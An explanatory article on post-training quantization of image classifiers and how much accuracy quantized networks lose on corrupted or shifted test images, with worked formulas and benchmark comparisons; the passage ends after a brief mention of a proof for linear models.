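# Post-training quantization and robustness to corrupted or shifted inputs

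## How post-training quantization works and how corruption robustness is tested

Post-training quantization makes a trained neural network smaller and reduces the computation needed to run it. It replaces the network's millions of numbers, usually stored in a 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point format, with integers of eight bits, four bits or fewer. Engineers use it to fit image classifiers into phones, drones, cars and microcontrollers, where memory and power are limited. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Fournarakis et al., 2021), moving from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory use fourfold and the computation for matrix multiplication sixteenfold.

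The integers only approximate the original numbers, so a quantized network can make mistakes that the full-precision model (the network before quantization) does not. Developers usually check for these mistakes on clean test images from the same source as the training data, and they often find almost none at 8 bits. Cameras in use also produce noisy, blurred, foggy and badly lit images. The quantized network may fall further behind the full-precision model on these images, and testing only on clean images would not reveal this.

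### The quantizer

A network processes an image layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a block of weights and adds up the products. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every image. The layer then usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The results are the layer's activations, which change with each image and become the next layer's input.

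The usual quantizer spaces its values evenly, because integer hardware handles even spacing efficiently. It has three settings: the bit-width b, the step size s, and an integer z that hardware engineers call the zero point. To store a number x, the quantizer divides it by the step size, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero point and cuts off anything that does not fit into b bits:

n = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

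Here "clamp" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 2ᵇ − 1 into 2ᵇ − 1. The approximate value of x is then

x̂ = s × (n − z)

These formulas fix a clipping range, the interval that x̂ can cover, which runs from −s × z to s × (2ᵇ − 1 − z). In practice, one chooses the range first and computes s and z from it. *TTAQ* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, takes the smallest and largest values in the data, sets s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1), and converts −min / s to an integer to get z. The zero point must be an integer so that real zero is represented exactly, because ReLU and the padding around image borders produce many exact zeros. The white paper *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) explains that, for the same reason, a range that does not contain zero must be extended to include it, so values between 2.1 and 3.5 get the range 0 to 3.5.

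Suppose a quantizer uses 4 bits to cover the range 0 to 6. Four bits give 16 levels, or 15 steps, so the step size is 6 / 15 = 0.4, with the zero point at 0. Dividing 1.3 by 0.4 gives 3.25, which rounds to 3 and converts back to 1.2. Dividing 9 by 0.4 gives 22.5, which is clipped to the largest integer, 15, and converts back to 6.

Rounding error, as with 1.3, is at most half a step, which is 0.2 here, while clipping error, as with 9, has no upper limit. Extra bits reduce only the rounding error. Using 8 bits over the same range shrinks the step to about 0.024, but 9 still becomes 6. Widening the range to 0 to 9 would avoid clipping the 9, but at 4 bits it would increase the step to 0.6 and round every other number more coarsely.

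Choosing the range is therefore a trade-off, and the choice matters a lot at low bit-widths. The simplest rule, min-max, covers all values from smallest to largest, so a single outlier can make the quantization step larger for every other value. Another rule minimizes the mean squared error between original and quantized values, and a third ignores the most extreme percentiles. Nagel and colleagues compared several rules for the activations of MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices with 71.72% accuracy at full precision, and left its weights unquantized. At 8 bits, min-max gave 70.96% accuracy and mean squared error gave 71.35%. At 4 bits, they gave 0.53% and 13.57%, and even the best rule, which treats the last layer separately to preserve the ranking of the class scores, reached only 30.94%.

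### Which numbers share a range, and when it is set

A layer's weights can all share one step size (per-tensor quantization), or each output channel can have its own (per-channel quantization). A channel is the output of one filter, and filters in the same layer can have weights of very different sizes. If the shared step suits the filter with the largest weights, a filter with small weights may have only two or three levels to use. On MobileNetV2 with 4-bit weights, Nagel and colleagues measured accuracies of 13.77% per tensor and 27.17% per channel, using the same rule for setting the range. At 8 bits the difference was 0.31 points.

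Activations are harder to quantize per channel because hardware adds up products across input channels, and it would have to rescale them first if each channel had its own scale. According to *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025), convolutional networks commonly use a separate range for each channel of weights and one activation range shared by all channels in a layer.

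Some schemes quantize only the weights and leave the activations in floating point, which saves memory but gives up most of the gain from integer arithmetic. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) does this with 4-bit weights, shrinking DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 84 to 26 megabytes. When a scheme quantizes both weights and activations, its bit-widths are written in the form W4A8, which means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

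Weight-only schemes can also work without sample data, because the weights are already known. Setting activation ranges usually requires a calibration set, a small and usually unlabelled sample of images. The engineer runs these images through the network, records each layer's activations and uses them to choose the ranges.

In static quantization, those ranges stay fixed while the network is in use. If a layer's activations never exceeded 6 on the calibration images, the range may end at 6, and a later activation of 9 would be clipped to 6. Dynamic quantization computes the range from each input, so an image that produces a 9 would get a range up to 9 and a coarser step. Abushahla and colleagues describe dynamic ranges as often more accurate but slower, because the device must gather statistics for every input. Small devices therefore mostly use static ranges, which can become wrong when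 the images change.

### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization (PTQ) starts from an already trained network. It needs no labels and at most a few batches of images for calibration, which helps when the training data are private or no longer available. Nagel and colleagues find that PTQ is usually enough to produce 8-bit networks with close to full-precision accuracy. Besides setting ranges, some PTQ methods tune how individual weights are rounded, using only the calibration set.

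Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates rounding during training. In each forward pass, the software quantizes weights and activations and converts them straight back to floating point, so the training loss includes the effect of rounding error. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't learn through it. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, treats the quantizer's slope as 1 inside the clipping range and 0 outside it during the backward pass. Training updates a floating-point copy of the weights, which gradually moves to values where rounding raises the loss less. QAT generally preserves accuracy better than post-training quantization at low bit-widths, but it requires labelled training data and a training run, often to fine-tune an existing network.

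*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of quantized networks on corrupted images, covers three quantization methods, all of which use quantization-aware training (QAT). Its results show how much performance networks lose at low precision when they can adjust to it during training. Networks quantized after training can't adjust in this way, so they could well lose more.

### ImageNet-C and other shifted test sets

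The standard test of robustness to degraded images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
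| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Many of the corruptions imitate defects that have a physical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and motion blur comes from a moving camera. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, so the benchmark contains 75 altered versions of the validation set. Every version uses the same photographs, so a drop in accuracy reflects the corruption rather than a harder choice of objects.

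Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four others for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They also distinguish ImageNet-C, which measures average performance on corruptions not designed for any particular network, from tests of adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change an attacker could design for a particular network.

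Their summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others, fog more so than a change in brightness, and the score allows for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each corruption c,

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the error rates of the network under test at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions, in percent, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, the 18-layer network ResNet-18 scores 84.7 and the deeper ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

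A network can have a low mCE simply because its error rate is low everywhere. To measure how much a network declines under corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corruption errors before comparing it with AlexNet. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, because it loses more accuracy between clean and corrupted images even though it makes fewer mistakes on the corrupted ones. Comparisons between a quantized network and its original also need to account for clean accuracy, because quantization usually lowers it.

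Three other test sets use images from a different source or in a different style instead of damaged images. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, which has 9,991 photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. PACS is used to test a network on a style left out of its training. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroidery. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

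Robustness to one kind of shift does not always carry over to another. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to unaltered images from new sources. Hendrycks and colleagues were more optimistic because some training methods that help on ImageNet-C also helped on ImageNet-R and on real blurry photographs, though not on shop fronts from another country. Testing a quantization method on ImageNet-C therefore measures its robustness only to synthetic corruption.

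### Three ways to report the loss

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop from quantization, which is full-precision accuracy minus quantized accuracy on the same images, in percentage points. It can be computed on clean or corrupted images.

The relative drop is the share of a network's clean accuracy that it loses on corrupted images, or (clean − corrupted) / clean. In RobustMQ, the full-precision ResNet-18 has 71.06% accuracy on clean images and 32.78% on average over the ImageNet-C corruptions, so its relative drop is (71.06 − 32.78) / 71.06 = 53.87%. Comparing this figure with the quantized network's relative drop shows the effect of quantization.

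The extra loss under shift is the points that quantization costs on shifted images minus the points it costs on clean ones. If it is zero, the clean test already gave the full price. DeiT-S with 4-bit weights, in the results of Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues, shows how the measures relate:

| | Full precision | 4-bit weights | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 79.85% | 78.94% | 0.91 |
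| Contrast corruption, severity 5 | 39.46% | 33.84% | 5.62 |
| Relative drop | 50.6% | 57.1% | |

Quantization loses 5.62 points on the corrupted inputs and 0.91 on clean ones, so the extra loss under shift is 4.71 points. This is a harsh case, with the largest loss among the severe corruptions that they list. Their table reports the full 5.62 points as the "Quantization-Induced Robustness Gap", without subtracting the clean loss. Subtracting it changes little here because the clean loss is so small, but it can change a lot at lower bit-widths. In TTAQ, Xiao and colleagues separate the two parts. In one of their W2A4 tests on ImageNet-C, with a method that keeps adjusting the network to incoming images, the loss from quantization was 12.22 points, of which 10 were already lost on clean data.

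Whether quantization appears to harm a network's robustness depends partly on whether robustness is measured by relative drop or extra loss. If quantization took exactly 2 points from the ResNet-18 above on both clean and corrupted images, the extra loss would be zero, but the relative drop would rise from 53.9% to 55.4% because the same 38.28-point gap would be divided by a lower clean accuracy. If it instead cut both accuracies by a tenth, the relative drop would stay the same, but the extra loss would be about −3.8 points, because a tenth of 71.06 is more than a tenth of 32.78.

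Taori and colleagues correct for clean accuracy in a more demanding way. They fit a curve through many ordinary models that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on clean ones, and define "effective robustness" as the accuracy a model achieves above that curve. Applied to quantization, this method would test whether the quantized network does worse on shifted images than an ordinary network with the same, slightly lower, clean accuracy. Fitting the curve requires a large collection of models, whereas measuring the extra loss under shift requires only the original and quantized networks.

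### Two meanings of "quantization robustness"

Many papers use "robustness" to mean tolerance to changes in how a network is quantized, rather than to changes in the images. Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, want a network that loses little accuracy when it is quantized after training, at whatever bit-width the device has the resources for at the moment. Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Quantization*, want one that also tolerates small changes in the step size, since chips from different makers round and clip differently. In their example, a ResNet-18 trained for 4 bits lost 58% in accuracy when the step size was off by less than 2%.

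One remedy is to push the weights toward a uniform distribution during training, which is provably less sensitive to the step size than the usual bell-shaped one. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with 3-bit weights and activations from 38.4% to 66.5% after post-training quantization. These figures are for ordinary ImageNet images and don't measure accuracy on corrupted ones, such as images with fog.

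"Tolerance to quantization" is a clearer name for this property. A test of it changes the network's numbers but not the images, while a test of robustness to shifted inputs changes the images. A quantized network tested on ImageNet-C faces both changes at once, and good results on each alone do not guarantee a good result on the two together. Using "robustness" for both properties has already caused some confusion in the literature. In RobustMQ, Xiao and colleagues list the method of Alizadeh and colleagues beside defences against adversarial images, although its stated aim is to limit the loss from quantization itself.

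## Accuracy lost on corrupted images at each bit-width

RobustMQ, the 2023 benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, covers four convolutional networks at four bit-widths on all of ImageNet-C. All of its quantized networks used quantization-aware training, so the figures are included only for comparison with the PTQ results below.

### Convolutional networks that adjust to rounding during training

Xiao and colleagues started from full-precision versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and RegNetX-600M, a small network found by an automated search for efficient designs. They trained quantized versions of each on the ImageNet training set at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, using three quantization-aware training (QAT) methods that differ mainly in how they treat activations. DoReFa cuts activations off at 0 and 1, PACT learns the upper cut-off during training, and LSQ learns the step size. Of the 48 combinations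 of network, bit-width and method, 12 failed to train, nine of them at 2 bits, and Xiao and colleagues tested the other 36.

The table gives results for DoReFa on ResNet-18 and LSQ on ResNet-50, since LSQ was the only method that produced a working 2-bit ResNet-50. The last column is the extra accuracy loss under shift. A negative loss means the quantized network did better than the original.

| Network and method | Bits | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean loss | Corrupted loss | Extra loss |
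|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DoReFa | 32 | 71.06% | 32.78% | | | |
| | 8 | 71.51% | 31.70% | −0.45 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| | 6 | 71.15% | 31.79% | −0.09 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| | 4 | 70.60% | 30.88% | 0.46 | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| | 2 | 62.31% | 23.30% | 8.75 | 9.48 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, LSQ | 32 | 76.63% | 40.37% | | | |
| | 8 | 77.54% | 40.06% | −0.91 | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| | 6 | 77.36% | 40.04% | −0.73 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
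| | 4 | 76.99% | 39.48% | −0.36 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| | 2 | 69.83% | 29.64% | 6.80 | 10.73 | 3.93 |

At 6 and 8 bits, both quantized networks are more accurate than their originals on clean images but slightly less accurate on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The gain on clean images probably comes from the additional training during QAT rather than from the rounding.

All 36 quantized networks in the benchmark score below their originals on corrupted images, and all 36 lose more accuracy on these images than on clean ones. This extra loss is between 0.7 and 2.0 points for 35 of the networks and 3.9 points for the 2-bit ResNet-50. It averages 1.1 points at 8 bits, 1.1 at 6 bits and 1.4 at 4 bits, over the 11 networks that trained successfully at each width. So for these networks, testing only on clean images underestimates the accuracy lost to quantization by about a point, and bit-width makes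 little difference to this gap until the width drops below 4 bits.

### The 2-bit networks and the choice of measure

Xiao and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about 2 bits, writing that the loss under corruption "far exceeds" the loss on clean images. They cite the 2-bit DoReFa ResNet-18, which has a relative drop of 62.61%, compared with 53.87% for the original model.

Measured in points, this example does not support the claim. The 2-bit network loses 8.75 points on clean images and 9.48 on corrupted ones, and the extra loss of 0.73 points is the smallest of any quantized ResNet-18 in the benchmark, including the 8-bit ones. The relative drop is still larger on corrupted images, where the 2-bit network loses 29% of the original network's accuracy, compared with 12% on clean images.

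The comparison reverses when measured by error rate instead of accuracy, with 2-bit quantization causing a larger relative increase in errors on clean images than on corrupted ones. On clean images, the error rate rises from 28.94% for the original network to 37.69% for the 2-bit network, a relative increase of 30%. On corrupted images, it rises from 67.22% to 76.70%, a relative increase of 14%.

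These calculations are all valid, but they measure different things. For someone deciding whether to deploy a quantized network, the loss in percentage points is probably the most useful, because it gives the number of additional mistakes per hundred images. By that measure, the claim does not hold for ResNet-18 but has some support from ResNet-50, where the 2-bit network loses 10.73 points on corrupted images and 6.80 on clean ones. Only three 2-bit networks trained successfully, so the evidence at this width is limited.

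Quantization can also make predictions less stable with little loss of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues ran the networks on ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C in which each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames, and counted how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. The full-precision ResNet-50 changes its prediction 7.2% of the time, the 4-bit LSQ version 11.1% and the 2-bit version 20.7%. The 4-bit network lost less than a point of accuracy on ImageNet-C, but its predictions change about 50% more often than the full-precision network's. This could matter for a camera that tracks an object over time.

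On adversarial images, by contrast, lower bit-widths generally keep more accuracy. Under the worst of several small attacks, the 2-bit DoReFa ResNet-18 classifies 5.55% of images correctly, compared with 1.30% for the full-precision network.

### Which corruptions cost the most

Xiao and colleagues rank the corruptions by how much accuracy quantized networks retain under each. Impulse noise does the most damage to ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and RegNetX-600M, while glass blur does the most damage to MobileNetV2. Changes in brightness do the least damage to all four. Quantized versions of ResNet-18 lose about 76% of their clean accuracy under impulse noise and about 16% under changes in brightness.

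This ranking mostly reflects how hard each corruption is for the network even without quantization. The full-precision ResNet-18 also does worst under impulse noise, at 19.76%, and best under brightness, at 60.05%. Subtracting the quantized accuracy from the full-precision accuracy for each corruption isolates the loss from quantization and gives a different order. For ResNet-18 at 4 bits, all three QAT methods lose the most on contrast, defocus blur and pixelation, between 3.2 and 4.7 points each. They lose a point or less on Gaussian noise, even though noise is among the hardest corruptions for the network.

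At 2 bits, the differences between corruptions are harder to interpret. The DoReFa network loses 12.1 points on pixelation and only 5.4 on glass blur, but the full-precision network has just 21.88% accuracy under glass blur, which leaves less room for a drop.

### Vision transformers quantized after training

With PTQ the extra loss can be much larger. The clearest figures come from *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026), which measured uncorrected quantized networks as the baseline for a correction method. Its main network is ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information across them. The network was tested on 5,000 images for each of the 15 corruptions, at severity 5 only. Using all 50,000 images per corruption changes the averages by at most 0.15 points at every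 bit-width.

They also report the clean accuracy of the same networks on 5,000 images, which makes it possible to work out the extra loss.

| ViT-B | Quantizer | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean loss | Corrupted loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | | 84.3% | 55.58% | | | |
| W8A8 | PTQ4ViT | 84.1% | 54.36% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| W6A6 | PTQ4ViT | 82.7% | 47.68% | 1.6 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
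| W4A4 | AdaLog | 82.9% | 47.30% | 1.4 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| W3A3 | AdaLog | 76.8% | 28.35% | 7.5 | 27.2 | 19.7 |

At 8 bits the extra loss is about a point, as it was for the convolutional networks. At W4A4 the network loses 1.4 points on clean images, which many developers would accept, but 8.3 points on severely corrupted ones. At W3A3 it keeps about nine tenths of its clean accuracy but only half of its corrupted accuracy. The relative drop also rises, from 34% in full precision to 43% at W4A4 and 63% at W3A3, so the choice of measure does not change the conclusion here.

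The lack of QAT probably explains part of the contrast with RobustMQ. But the networks also differ, and Xiao and colleagues averaged over all five severities while Cha and colleagues used only the worst. Neither study ran QAT and PTQ on the same network with the same test.

Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* that the gap between ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-C widens markedly as the bit-width falls. Cha and colleagues' result agrees, but it is not fully independent because they follow Deng, Luo and colleagues' quantization protocol.

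### How much depends on the quantizer

W6A6 and W4A4 score almost the same in the table because they use different quantizers. PTQ4ViT and AdaLog are both PTQ methods designed for vision transformers. They differ most in how they handle the activations that follow two functions inside the transformer, softmax and GELU, whose outputs are very unevenly distributed. PTQ4ViT gives these activations two evenly spaced grids with different step sizes, and AdaLog spaces the levels logarithmically. Cha and colleagues also ran both quantizers at every bit-width, again on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

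| ViT-B, corrupted accuracy | AdaLog | PTQ4ViT |
|---|---|---|
| W8A8 | 53.91% | 54.36% |
| W6A6 | 54.79% | 47.69% |
| W4A4 | 47.30% | 18.93% |
| W3A3 | 28.35% | 0.35% |

On corrupted images, the W6A6 network is only 0.8 points less accurate than full precision with AdaLog, but 7.9 points less accurate with PTQ4ViT. At W4A4, the two quantizers are 28 points apart. The large 6-bit loss in the earlier table is therefore specific to one quantizer, and bit-width alone is a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted images.

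Clean accuracy also doesn't reliably predict corrupted accuracy across quantizers. PTQ4ViT at W4A4 reaches 76.62% on a separate set of 10,240 clean images, close to the 76.8% that AdaLog reaches at W3A3 on the smaller clean set. Under corruption, PTQ4ViT scores 18.93% and AdaLog scores 28.35%. The clean sets differ, but full precision scores 85.16% on one and 84.3% on the other, a difference far too small to explain a gap of more than nine points.

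Cha and colleagues also tested W4A8, a common format on devices whose arithmetic units work with 8-bit activations, to separate the effect of quantizing the weights from that of quantizing the activations. With AdaLog, this network scores 54.12% under corruption at W4A8, which is 0.24 points below W8A8 and 1.5 points below full precision. Reducing the activations from 8 to 4 bits lowers the score to 47.30%, so nearly all of this network's drop from W8A8 to W4A4 comes from the activations.

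### Noise, drawings and other shifts

ViT-B and ResNet-18 lose the most accuracy on different corruptions. In Cha and colleagues' per-corruption results for ViT-B, accuracy under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise falls by about 42 points between W8A8 and W3A3, from about 56% to about 14%. It falls by 13 points under brightness and 16 under JPEG compression. Even at W6A6, with PTQ4ViT, accuracy under the three noise corruptions is about 12 points lower than at W8A8, while under frost and brightness it is less than 2 points lower. In the 4-bit ResNet-18, Gaussian noise was one of the corruptions that reduced accuracy least, so results for one network do not show which corruptions will reduce another's accuracy most.

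The accuracy loss also widens on images from other sources, though usually less than on corrupted images. The step from W4A4 to W3A3 gives the clearest comparison because both networks use AdaLog. In that step, ViT-B loses 6.1 points on clean ImageNet, 19.0 on ImageNet-C, 12.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and 10.8 on ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-R loss is not strictly comparable with the clean one because ImageNet-R has fewer classes.

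Cha and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B on DomainNet-126 photographs of 126 kinds of object, quantized it and tested it on clip art, paintings and sketches of the same objects. Going from W4A4 to W3A3 reduced accuracy by 2.2 points on held-out photographs and 8.9 points on the other three styles.

### Quantizing only the weights

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues quantize only the weights, using a method called HQQ that chooses its settings by optimizing against the weights. In their table of severe corruptions, 4-bit DeiT-S loses 5.62 points of accuracy on contrast, 4.30 on Gaussian noise, 4.06 on shot noise and 3.90 on impulse noise. These are the worst cases, picked to illustrate the problem, so the average loss over all 15 corruptions could be a good deal lower.

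They also took DeiT-S down to 3 and 2 bits, and reported the mean accuracy over the same four corruptions. Set beside the full-precision and 4-bit figures, this gives a complete series:

| DeiT-S weights | Clean accuracy | Mean of four corruptions | Clean loss | Corrupted loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.9% | 34.0% | | | |
| 4 bits | 78.9% | 29.5% | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
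| 3 bits | 73.6% | 12.1% | 6.2 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| 2 bits | 4.6% | 0.2% | 75.2 | 33.7 | −41.5 |

The 3-bit network is dangerous because it still classifies almost three quarters of clean images correctly but has lost nearly two thirds of the original's accuracy on these corruptions. At 2 bits the extra loss is strongly negative, but only because the network has stopped working altogether and had more accuracy to lose on clean images. A small or negative extra loss is a good sign only when clean accuracy has held up.

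These figures are somewhat at odds with the W4A8 result for ViT-B, where 4-bit weights lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on average. DeiT-S is a smaller network, the quantizers are different, and the DeiT-S average covers only the four worst corruptions. Any of these could account for the gap.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues found a similar loss on PACS. Quantization leaves DeiT-S's accuracy at 96.38% on the styles it was trained on but lowers it from 68.59% to 64.57% on unseen sketches. This too is the largest loss in the table, and the next three, for DeiT-S and the smaller DeiT-T, are between 1.2 and 1.4 points.

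The ResNet-50 lost 0.15 points of accuracy under impulse noise. But quantization shrank it only from 97.79 to 91.02 megabytes, so most of its weights must have stayed in their original format. The small loss is therefore not evidence that convolutional networks tolerate 4-bit weights better.

### Eight-bit networks in deployed software

Many deployed networks use 8 bits, and two studies test 8-bit networks with the software that engineers use in practice. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, compiled 26 networks that estimate the number of people in a photograph. They used TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks on its processors, to make 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions. They made the 8-bit versions by post-training quantization, calibrated on 100 to 690 clean training images. In 16 of the 26 networks, some operations stayed at 16 or 32 bits because the software did not support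 them at 8 bits or because they were sensitive to rounding.

Hasan and Peng tested crowd-counting networks on four collections of photographs with 23 corruptions, including rain, lens flare, low light and video compression, at three severities. They measure the mean absolute error, which is the average number of people by which a network's count is off. Their main measure is the percentage increase in this error from clean to corrupted images for the same version of the network.

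Combining the 26 networks with the four collections gives 104 comparisons between 8 and 32 bits. Corruption raises the 8-bit network's error by a smaller percentage in 60 of them and by a larger one in 44, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The median absolute difference from 32 bits is 1.91 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for the 16-bit networks. The corruptions themselves raise error far more. At full precision, blurring the distant part of the crowd nearly doubles the error on average, and Gaussian noise raises it by 82%. These two corruptions also produce some of the largest differences between the 8-bit and full-precision networks, with medians of about 6 points.

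A smaller percentage increase in error under corruption does not always mean a better network. On the ShanghaiTech A collection, corruption raises the error of STEERER-HRNet by 27% in full precision and by 21% at 8 bits. But the 8-bit version has a higher error on both clean photographs (59.1 people, compared with 54.4 in full precision) and corrupted ones (71.3, compared with 68.9). Its percentage increase is smaller because quantization raised the clean error, the baseline for the percentage, more than the corrupted error.

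Some networks become much more fragile when quantized, even though the changes across networks are small and mixed on average. MCNN, the smallest of the 26, has almost the same error on clean ShanghaiTech B images at 8 bits as in full precision (18.2 and 18.3 people), but its average error on corrupted images rises from 41.9 to 52.4.

In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) converted eight networks to 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers using two software tools for phones, Google's TensorFlow Lite and Apple's CoreML. They tested the networks on corrupted versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), on wildlife photographs from cameras not represented in the training data, and on film and product reviews from new sources. They measured accuracy and counted disagreements,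 the inputs on which the quantized network gives a different answer from the original.

Most of the changes in accuracy are below one point, and the quantized network is more accurate in 86 of the 292 comparisons on digits and small photographs. The largest extra loss on these images is 3.03 points, for a ResNet-20 that CoreML converted to 8 bits. It gains 0.36 points on clean CIFAR-10 images but loses 2.67 under Gaussian noise. The same network gains 1.98 points under zoom blur.

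Quantized models disagreed with their originals more often on shifted data than on clean data in 241 of 294 cases. When TensorFlow Lite converted LeNet-1, a very small digit classifier, to 8 bits, the network changed its answer on 14 of 10,000 clean digits and on 542 of 10,000 digits with artificial fog. Its accuracy on the foggy digits rose by 0.78 points, which means many of the changes cancelled each other out in the accuracy score.

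One network, the DenseNet-121 that Hu and colleagues trained to identify animals in the wildlife photographs, failed outright. At 8 bits, it lost 18.96 points with TensorFlow Lite and 8.34 with CoreML on pictures from familiar cameras, and 10.91 and 5.18 points on pictures from new cameras. With both tools, the loss was smaller under shift than on clean data, and a developer who ran only the ordinary clean test would have caught the problem.

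## How a shifted input makes quantization errors more costly

Post-training quantization rounds a network's weights once, before deployment, so the errors in the weights are the same for clean and corrupted images. Yet ViT-B at 3 bits lost 7.5 points of accuracy on clean images and 27.2 on severely corrupted ones. Corruption may amplify the errors before they reach the class scores, or errors of the same size may change more predictions. Both probably happen, but measurements on vision transformers mostly support the second explanation.

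### Larger inputs magnify weight errors

If rounding changes one weight by d, the layer's output changes by d times the input, so the same rounding error does more damage when the input is large. For a whole filter, the output error is

e = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + d₃x₃ + …

Suppose the inputs are independent and each has mean m and variance v. The error then has mean mΣd and variance vΣd², and its expected square is

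E[e²] = m²(Σd)² + vΣd²

The first term depends on the sum of the rounding errors, so errors with opposite signs cancel. The second term depends on their squares, which can't cancel because they are never negative.

Suppose four weights have rounding errors of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The errors add up to 0.2, so (Σd)² is 0.04, and Σd² is also 0.04. With input variance v = 1 and mean m = 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.05. If a change in the images raises m to 1.5, the expected squared error becomes 2.25 × 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.13, which is 2.6 times as large, even though the weights are the same. If the rounding errors were 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, their sum would be zero and a change in the mean would have no effect, but doubling the variance would still double the expected squared error.

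If rounding errors are independent and average zero, (Σd)² equals Σd² on average, as in the example, and the formula simplifies to (m² + v)Σd². *FP8 Quantization* (2022) derives the same factor for a product of quantized weights and quantized inputs. Its formula also has a second term, in which the rounding error of the inputs is scaled by the size of the weights. The weights don't depend on the image, so a shift affects that term only by changing the rounding error of the inputs.

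Engineers can remove the mean part of the error with a bias correction, a constant added to the layer's output, as *Product-Aware Deterministic Rounding for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (2026) explains. In the example, the mean error on clean data is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and subtracting it leaves a squared error of 0.04. But the constant is right only for the calibration mean. When m rises to 1.5, the mean error becomes 0.3, the correction still removes only 0.1, and the squared error doubles to 0.08. Without the correction, it would be 0.13.

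Real inputs are also correlated, so weight errors can cancel on clean data. *Product-Aware Deterministic Rounding* describes weight errors that cancel for every input in a given distribution. For example, if two inputs are always equal on clean images, errors of 0.1 and −0.1 in their weights cancel exactly, and no test on clean images would find them. If camera noise with variance 1 then changes each input independently, the expected squared error rises from zero to 0.02.

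A larger output error does not always mean more mistakes, because its effect on predictions depends on its size relative to the differences between class scores. If a corruption doubled every input to the last layer, the error and those differences would double together.

In TTAQ, Xiao and colleagues use a similar decomposition for corrupted activations, but their second term compares the average squared weight before and after rounding, whereas the formula above uses the squares of the individual errors. With a step size of 1, the weights 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.4 round to 1, 0, 0 and 0. The weights and their squares each sum to 1 before and after rounding, so both of TTAQ's terms are zero. But the individual errors are 0.2, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 0.4. TTAQ's remedy, weight normalization, aims to make the two terms zero, so it can remove the error that grows with the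 input's mean but may leave the error that grows with the input's variance.

### A proof for linear models

Deng and colleagues prove that quantizing a linear model's weights to n bits always increases its loss on shifted inputs, by an amount proportional to 2^(−2n). Each extra bit therefore cuts this increase to about a quarter.

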